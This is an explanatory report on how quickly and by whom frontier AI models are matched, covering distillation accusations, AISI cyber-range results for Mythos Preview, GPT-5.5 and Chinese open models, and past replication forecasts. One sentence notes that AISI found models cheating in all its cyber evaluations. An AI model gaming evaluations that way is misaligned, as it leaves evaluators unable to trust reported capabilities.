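Soon after R1 appeared, newspapers reported that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training it on outputs from OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek did this, its papers and chips would explain less of its success than they seem to, and access to o1 would explain more.

OpenAI told reporters it had seen some evidence of distillation but did not publish that evidence. In February 2026, according to press reports, it repeated the accusation in a memo to a US House committee and said the practice was continuing. It is not known to have released account records that would let outsiders check either claim.

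DeepSeek answered the original accusation during the peer review of its September 2025 *Nature* paper. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's training text, collected from the web, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not included these on purpose.

R1-Zero is the best evidence for DeepSeek's account. It scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 without any worked examples in its final training, so copied reasoning could have helped mainly through the base model, V3. V3's training text ended in July 2024, before o1 was available, and GPT-4o would have been a poor source of reasoning to copy because it scored only 9.3% on the same test. But DeepSeek has not published V3's training data, so outsiders have to trust its description of what the data contained.

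DeepSeek also reported a test on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, too early to have learned from o1. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. The test shows that a model can improve its reasoning without learning from o1, but 22.3% is far below R1's score.

Two outside researchers found the denial credible. Scientific American reported that Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. In the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, another referee, Subbarao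 Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said the company had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review.

DeepSeek's experiments show how useful distillation can be when the teacher's reasoning is visible. Reinforcement learning alone brought one of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter models to 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples generated with R1. OpenAI therefore had a strong commercial reason to hide o1's chain of thought. Once R1's reasoning was public, other groups could distil from it and no longer needed o1.

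### What only the original developer can see

A developer that sells access to its model can see which customers send unusual numbers of requests and what they ask for. Outsiders learn this only if the developer tells them.

Anthropic did so in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's breakdown:

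| Company | Exchanges | Capabilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools and coding |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the three companies using technical data such as internet addresses, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also had an interest in the dispute, since it competes with all three and has argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026) described the accusation as part of a long-running argument over what separates fraud from normal industry practice. The accusation concerns Claude, so it is not evidence about how DeepSeek matched o1. DeepSeek's reply to the *Nature* referees does not address the accusation.

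The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the total, yet Huang and colleagues needed only tens of thousands of examples to approach o1-preview in mathematics. Some heavy use also has an innocent explanation. DeepSeek compared R1 with models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its paper, and the scores it reported for R1 on GPQA Diamond used 64 answers to each question. With 198 questions, testing a rival in the same way would take

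198 × 64 = 12,672 requests

for one benchmark. A developer would have to look at the content of the requests, as Anthropic says it did, to distinguish such testing from the collection of training data.

Anthropic's traffic data probably added little to what was known about who was likely to follow. All three companies had already released strong models, so any careful observer would have considered them candidates. The data were more informative about timing and which skills each company wanted to improve. Anthropic said it had detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training.

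The signal also misses some followers, because each developer sees only the use of its own models. A follower that trains on R1's public reasoning, or relies on its own reinforcement learning as DeepSeek says it did, does not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records.

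## Who is matching Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. It offered access only to organisations it chose, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Most rivals therefore could not use it, whereas they could pay to use o1-preview as soon as OpenAI released it.

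### What Anthropic released and withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, that would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, but it hoped to offer other models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

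Anthropic published benchmark scores and a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. It also published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, so that it could later prove what it had found.

Anthropic kept secret how it had made the model so capable. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as calling the details of the advance "research-sensitive" and saying it had told external reviewers more.

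Despite the restrictions, the programme let some competitors see what Mythos Preview could do. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA all took part, and all train large models of their own. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, so Anthropic must have had a working version by March.

### Forecasts of who would follow

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It named no company and gave no date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before their release, was equally general. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the same month, called it "likely that more models with these capabilities will be developed". In May AISI wrote that access to such capabilities "may diffuse over time", in AISI's *How fast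 is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

According to the website gentic.news, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that Chinese developers would match Mythos in 12 months. That would give them until at least April 2027.

Citizen Hacker's anonymously written *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* gave an 85% probability that downloadable models would match Mythos in reasoning, software engineering and cybersecurity before the end of 2026. It estimated that the time such models needed to catch up had fallen from 440 days to 106. A 106-day period starting on 7 April 2026 ended on 22 July, while a 440-day period will end on 21 June 2027. The forecast therefore depends on the recent, faster pace continuing.

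### The 32-step test

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To finish, a model must complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

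| Model | AISI's report | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

In this section, a comparable system is one that finishes at least 3 of 10 attempts, as the first version of Mythos Preview did. GPT-5.5 barely meets this standard and would fall short of one set by the newer version. AISI noted that later versions of a model can change estimates of what the leading models can do. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

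Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar success rates. A result of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even if both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. Being the first model to finish is also partly luck, since a model with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts.

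AISI also tests models on shorter, isolated hacking tasks, but by May these had become too easy to distinguish the leading models. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

On The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same money would buy about 70 attempts with the cheaper model. But extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes get past the step where it usually stops.

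In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so someone has to check how a model reached the end before counting the attempt as a success. The Last Ones also has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. Equal results on it do not show that two models would do equally well against a well-defended company, much less in mathematics or biology.

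### How large was Anthropic's lead?

If Anthropic was only a few weeks ahead, several rivals would probably match Mythos Preview almost at once. Estimates of Anthropic's lead vary widely with the type of task. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that the model completed more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" tasks, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *How good is Mythos?*, by the blogger pointestimate, puts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 roughly two months ahead of the earlier trend on isolated tasks, with wide uncertainty.

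Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can build an exploit (a working attack on a known flaw), which is apparently the skill Mythos Preview had improved most.

Both figures compare the model with a trend, not with its nearest rival. According to thezvi, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that Mythos had moved Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead in general ability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the analysis was meaningful. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks, which fits Naam's reading.

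### OpenAI

GPT-5.5 also appeared in April 2026, the month Mythos Preview was announced. OpenAI could hardly have built it that quickly in response, so work on it was probably well under way before the public had heard of Mythos Preview, much as Google was working on Imagen before DALL-E 2 appeared.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the lead on this test, The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5, The Decoder reported.

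AISI then needed a harder test and spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

| Model | Attempts finished | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
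| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which notes that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. The times and costs are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which is the time of its fastest attempt. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and no human defenders were watching.

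Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* concluded from this that the Astra models were far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network. That is probably true, but the comparison uses results from two different tests. AISI had published no Zero Energy result for an Anthropic model and said it expected to test other laboratories' models later. The best indirect evidence for the conclusion is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten Claude Mythos 5 on the easier test, failed Zero Energy every time.

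The speed surprised AISI too. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, is quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* as saying "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer". CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* says that progress in 2026 had exceeded AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them.

### Chinese developers

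The leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated how far two of these open-weight models trailed the leaders. For each one, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
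|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) | Isolated tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Isolated tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than this estimate suggests. It scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

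Simply adding 4 to 7 months to 7 April would put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation, saying its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

In July AISI rated GLM-5.2 the best open-weight model it had tested, but it had only reached the level of closed models from February or earlier. Some journalists thought a Chinese developer had already caught up with Mythos. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 30 June 2026) reported that a new model rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities. However, Epoch AI points out that an attacker also has to design an exploit for the flaw.

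Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to compare with Mythos Preview. On 23 July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI reported that the assessment found Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. By then the leading models were better than April's, so Kimi K3 could have trailed them and still equalled Mythos Preview.

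The strongest Chinese candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* collects three outside assessments of it:

- Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.
- The US standards agency NIST, which CAISI belongs to, put it around four months behind the leading American systems.
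- The security research firm Irregular found that it finished 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra had finished 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios.

Anthropic's result suggests that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. NIST's estimate points the same way, because four months before August was April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Irregular's result does not settle the question, because it compares GLM-5.3 with a much newer model. AISI has published no result for GLM-5.3 on The Last Ones, so GLM-5.3 does not yet count as comparable by the test used here.

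The next system to match is GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. According to Fakti.bg, AISI said in December that open-weight models with abilities like those of the Astra models may appear in 2027. Adding the July lag of 4 to 7 months to GPT-6 Astra's release date gives January to April 2027.

### Google, Meta and xAI

AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no cyber evaluation devoted to a model from Google, Meta or xAI, so all three count as "no system known". Google is the most likely of the three to have built a matching system unnoticed, because it had its own chips, a long record of leading models and access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. This is inferred from what Google could do, and no published test confirms it.

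### Built and released are separate questions

The restricted releases of 2026 make it necessary to record two facts about each developer. In early December the record looked like this:

| Developer | Has it built a comparable system? | Who can use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, GPT-5.5 | Customers, through OpenAI's services |
| Z.AI | Possibly, GLM-5.3 | Anyone |
| Moonshot | Unclear, Kimi K3 | Anyone, if Moonshot published the weights in July as planned |
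| DeepSeek | Not with V4-Pro | Anyone |
| Google, Meta, xAI | No published result | – |

One of these seven developers has clearly passed the test, which gives a base rate of 14%. If all the others except DeepSeek had built a comparable system, the base rate would be 86%. That range is too wide to score any signal usefully.

Access to a model can also change while its abilities stay the same. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists notices that Mythos 5 had become unavailable and that Anthropic later restored it for some American organisations, after the US government lifted export controls. Anthropic still limits Mythos 5.2, its newest version, to vetted organisations. Someone tracking only general releases would record no Mythos model.

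Announced delays reveal that a model exists. Z.AI held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of extra safety testing, so it must have had a nearly finished model by then. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The delay did not mean that OpenAI had fallen behind, since AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December. But a company with a disappointing model could also blame safety for a delay, so an announcement of this kind is weak evidence of how good the model is.

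System cards and limited-access programmes are better evidence because they come with test results or named customers who have used the model. The scores in a system card are usually the developer's own. Outside evaluators run their own tests and can reveal unreleased models. AISI's May report, for example, showed that Anthropic had a stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one it had announced. However, testers depend on the developer for access to closed models, and a company can still keep a model secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year.

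All of these signals appear when a model is finished or nearly finished, so they give little warning. The best earlier signal is probably how close a developer's previous model came to the leaders on the same tests. GPT-5.4 was close to Mythos Preview on isolated tasks, and OpenAI was the first to match it. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model in AISI's July tests, and its successor became the closest Chinese candidate a month later. Two cases are weak evidence, and this signal would miss newcomers and any developer whose earlier models nobody had tested.

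## How forecasts about followers have turned out

Most forecasts about Mythos Preview are too recent to score. Several older forecasts can be checked, but nearly all of them predict how soon others would follow or how many would, and hardly any name an organisation.

### The six- to nine-month advantage

On 14 October 2020, less than five months after the GPT-3 paper, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford University and other universities met to discuss large language models. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, report a suggestion that developers might have only "a six- to nine-month advantage until others can reproduce their results". The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may reveal who said what, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate came from OpenAI's staff,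 who knew how hard GPT-3 had been to build, or from someone with less information.

The forecast does not say when the advantage begins or what counts as reproducing a result. Three possible starting points and three possible outcomes give nine answers, in months:

| Outcome | From GPT-3's completion (about October 2019) | From its publication (May 2020) | From the workshop (October 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
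| DeepMind finishes Gopher, December 2020 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Naver announces HyperCLOVA, May 2021 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Meta publishes OPT-175B, May 2022 | 31 | 23 | 19 |

Only two of the nine intervals fall within six to nine months. The forecast was right on the most natural reading, which runs from publication until another laboratory has a better model. But DeepMind kept its better model, Gopher, secret until December 2021, so an observer checking in March 2021 would have concluded that the estimate was too short. A deliberate copy, OPT-175B, took 23 months and may not have been good enough to count. The one to two years that Anderljung and colleagues later gave as typical fits the public record better, though it is too long for Gopher.

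The participants were talking about developers in general, so later systems are a fair test too. Inflection reached roughly half of GPT-4's training compute after eight months, and after eleven months Google had a model that users preferred to GPT-4. DeepSeek needed about four months to match o1, and OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks. The range was about right for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but too long for the two more recent systems. Some participants had expected replication times to shorten because ordinary technical progress would make such models easier to replicate.

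### Cottier's forecast of 20 more organisations

In December 2022 Cottier forecast how many more organisations would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. He reasoned that DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had cut the cost of matching GPT-3 by a factor of three. He assumed that ten times as many organisations could therefore afford such a model, because there are many more small budgets than large ones. About ten organisations had built one in the previous two years, so he expected about 100 more in the next two if there were enough skilled staff. He reduced this to 20 to allow for the shortage of experienced people.

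Cottier's second step assumes a power law, in which the number of organisations with more than x dollars to spend is proportional to

x^(−α)

A threefold fall in cost then multiplies the number of organisations that can afford the project by 3^α, so α has to be about 2.1 to give Cottier's factor of ten. If α were 1, the number would triple, and the forecast before adjusting for talent would be about 30 instead of 100. Cottier made that adjustment by intuition, so the final figure of 20 depends more on his judgement than on the calculation.

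Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* makes it possible to check the result. By the end of August 2024, 12 developers that were not on Cottier's list had trained a model with at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 30 times his threshold:

- five start-ups: Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral, Reka AI and xAI
- five technology companies: Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance and SenseTime
- two state-backed organisations: the oil company Saudi Aramco and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates.

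Several of these compute figures are guesses. Epoch AI allows for errors of up to a factor of 30 in its least certain estimates, but all 12 developers would still be at or above 10²³ FLOP if their figures were divided by 30.

Counting smaller models adds more organisations. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) searched in 15 languages besides English for models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The Chinese developers they found include DeepSeek, Baichuan and Huawei, none of which had a model on Cottier's list. This brings the total to at least 15 new organisations. Cohere and 01 AI probably count too, since both had models ranked above GPT-4 by the end of 2024.

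An upper limit is harder to set. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts 32 models above the threshold by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, about four times as many. If the number of organisations had grown as fast, Cottier's ten would have become 40, an increase of 30. The true figure is probably lower, because the leading developers each released many models. Another 94 models may have passed the threshold, but their developers disclosed too little to confirm it. A forecast of 20 therefore looks good, and a forecast of 100 was almost certainly too high.

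The forecast may have been right for the wrong reason. Cottier expected newcomers because matching GPT-3 had become cheaper, but that explains little about why the 12 developers in the list above entered. Each used at least 29 times the compute that the cheaper method required. They were trying to build much better models than GPT-3, which investors had become far more willing to fund after the success of ChatGPT.

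### Forecasts about secrecy and open release

Cottier also gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers of language models would publish less on average in every year from 2023 on than they did in 2022. This forecast has been correct so far. When he wrote, developers still almost always published their models' designs and settings, and he thought they had strong reasons to continue. Three months later, OpenAI left nearly all such details out of its GPT-4 report.

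Google followed in May 2023, when its report on PaLM 2 withheld the model's size and architecture. Google had published the size of the earlier PaLM, but PaLM 2's parameter count became public only through documents leaked to CNBC. Epoch AI had to estimate the training compute of Google's next major model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from benchmark scores and guesses about the hardware. Cottier had separately given a 65% chance that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models, and that forecast also appears correct.

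His list of the top three (OpenAI, Google and DeepMind) soon went out of date when Google merged its AI teams with DeepMind in April 2023. He had allowed for this by defining the group as whoever was leading at the time. Anthropic is a reasonable choice for third place, and including it doesn't change the result, because it didn't disclose the training compute of Claude 3 Opus either.

In another 70% forecast, which runs until the end of 2027, Cottier expected at least one developer to stay within a year of the best language models while deliberately spreading its capabilities. He named Meta as a candidate but noted that the company had taken about two years to match GPT-3.

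Meta at first looked like a good candidate to replicate GPT-4 with a downloadable model. By April 2024 it had released a dozen downloadable models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and Rahman and colleagues reported that it had committed to releasing more. But the largest downloadable model was still TII's Falcon-180B, with about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. In June 2024, *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) still named Meta and TII as the developers of the largest such models. Meta reached GPT-4's scale with Llama 3.1-405B only that July, 16 months after GPT-4's release, so no open developer had matched GPT-4's training compute within a year. DeepSeek's R1 followed o1 much more closely, in January 2025.

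Meta has since become a less reliable source of open models, as it no longer releases the weights of every leading model. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed Llama 4 Behemoth, with a planned 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, as still in training, and Meta is not publicly known to have released it. Meta launched Llama's successor in April 2026 but kept its weights private, according to Axios's *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). The Hindustan Times reported that in August Meta released a different model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

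Chinese developers took over much of this role. In September 2026 Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports Xiaomi's comparison on an index that combines several benchmarks, where Xiaomi's model scored 46.3, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 44. Cottier's forecast is on track if open developers stay this close to the leaders through 2027, though Meta is no longer the obvious example.

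The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts like these as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The forecasts about secrecy score (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 and (1 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.12. The forecast about open developers would also score 0.09 if it counts as correct, making the average 0.10. But if the slow response to GPT-4 makes it a failure, it scores 0.70² = 0.49 and the average rises to 0.23, barely better than answering 50% every time. Three forecasts, two of them closely related, are far too few to judge a forecaster.

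### Why it is easier to predict how soon than who

In 2026 Epoch AI put the general lag of open-weight models at about four months. This figure describes the best open model available at any time, so it can stay the same while the developer behind that model changes. The first three models in the following table led by training compute, and the last two by test results:

| Date | Leading downloadable model | Developer |
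|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta |
| April 2024 | Falcon-180B | TII |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | Meta |
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi |

An observer in 2026 could have correctly forecast a short lag but expected a company other than Xiaomi to be the follower. Xiaomi was not among the developers of GPT-3-like models that Cottier found, or among the 15 followers that had beaten GPT-4 by the end of 2024.

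There is a simple statistical reason for the difference. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of matching a new system within four months, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

In a made-up example, many laboratories each have an independent one-in-ten chance of replicating a frontier system within four months. A forecaster who names one of them will be wrong nine times out of ten, but one who predicts only that somebody will follow will probably be right. Adding more laboratories improves only the second forecaster's chances. Real laboratories' chances are not independent, since they use the same chips and read the same papers, but the example shows why a good record on timing is weak evidence that someone can pick the followers.

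Cottier expected the leaders to stay more than two years ahead of less well-funded organisations, but was "agnostic about the exact sets of actors" on either side of the gap because that seemed harder to predict. Epoch AI has since projected how many models will pass various compute thresholds, using trends in investment and in how training is concentrated near the frontier. These projections are useful for deciding how many models a regulation would cover, but not for predicting who will build them.

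Cottier's list of organisations that had matched GPT-3 can serve as a rough forecast of who would match GPT-4, although he did not offer it as one. The list has nine entries, counting Google and DeepMind (which later merged) as one and Microsoft and NVIDIA as another. Five of the nine (Google, Meta, NVIDIA, AI21 Labs and Zhipu AI) had a model ranked above the original GPT-4 by the end of 2024, a precision of 56%. The list's recall is 33%, because ten of the 15 followers were not on it.

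At least two of those ten, xAI and Mistral, did not exist when Cottier published his study, so no list of candidates from that time could have included them. Even a perfect choice among the organisations that existed then would have identified at most 13 of the 15, a recall of 87%. An observer can add new companies as they appear, but will then have less warning.

Predicting what kind of organisation would succeed was much easier than predicting which one. Cottier found that every GPT-3-like model came from a company or from a collaboration that included one. Of the 81 large models that Rahman and colleagues counted by April 2024, companies built 71, partnerships between companies and universities built six, and universities and government bodies built two each. Cottier's pattern therefore still held for 95% of the models, but thousands of companies fit it, so it can't identify which of them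 will succeed.

### How much of a model's performance comes from compute?

If compute largely determines performance, an observer should look mainly at who has the most chips, but chips will be a poorer guide if leading developers depend on secret techniques. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to separate the effects of compute and secret techniques in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, after correcting for random guessing.

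Their statistical model is

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

y is the corrected score and C is the training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period term measures progress shared by the whole field, the developer term measures how much better or worse each company does than others with the same compute, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

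Large developers also tend to train large models, so it is not obvious how much of their success to credit to compute. The study uses a method called Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the statistical model in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. The differences in score then divide as follows:

| Source of the differences | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
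|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | 45% |
| Shared progress and developers' own techniques | 21% | 19% |
| The individual model | 47% | 36% |

Developers' own techniques account for most of the middle row, at 14–18% of all differences. At the frontier, compute matters much more, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to it. They also divide the improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last:

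| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's techniques | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

This result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues took their figures for large closed models from a website's estimates, and their value for GPT-4.5 is 10²⁷·⁶, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵, about one-sixtieth of that. With Epoch AI's figure and Llama 2's 10²³·⁹, the contribution of compute becomes

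0.79 × (25.8 − 23.9) ≈ 1.5

which is about 60% of the improvement, instead of more than all of it. This is only a rough check, because a lower figure for GPT-4.5 would also change the other numbers in the statistical model. When Mertens and colleagues left out the models with figures from that website, compute was still the largest factor. The general conclusion is therefore more reliable than the 80–90%.

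### What this means for predicting followers

The study suggests that a developer without a great deal of compute is unlikely to match the best current models, which supports using a lack of chips to rule candidates out. It is much weaker evidence about which chip owners will succeed, because all 809 models come from organisations that had already decided to train one. Without data on companies that had the chips and chose to do something else, nobody can calculate the precision of chip ownership as a predictor.

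Compute is also a weaker predictor of which organisations can match a fixed level of performance. Among the major developers, the training compute needed to score a modest 15% on the test fell by a factor of 50 over the period. When smaller developers are included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. A follower trying to match last year's leading model may therefore need far less compute than the original developer used, and an observer who looks only for organisations with as many chips as that developer will miss it.

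The estimates of how much developers' own techniques improved efficiency would have misled anyone forecasting who would match o1. A small developer would have needed 60.5 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same performance, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek, the lowest figure among the ten major developers. DeepSeek, unlike Microsoft, was still among the first to match o1. The study excludes reasoning models such as o1 because the compute they use while answering is unknown, so it could not have measured the skill needed to match o1. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for compute, developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

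Mertens and colleagues fitted their statistical model to the same scores that it explains, so its fit does not show how well it would predict new ones. To test its predictions, a researcher could fit it to AI models released up to the end of 2023 and then forecast the scores of those released later. That test would still be easier than real forecasting, because the researcher would know how much compute the later models had used, whereas a forecaster has to guess this from chip purchases and announcements. The statistical model also has no developer term for a company that has never released a model, such as xAI or Mistral in early 2023. A forecaster would have to assign such a company the average for small developers, or judge it by the people it had hired.
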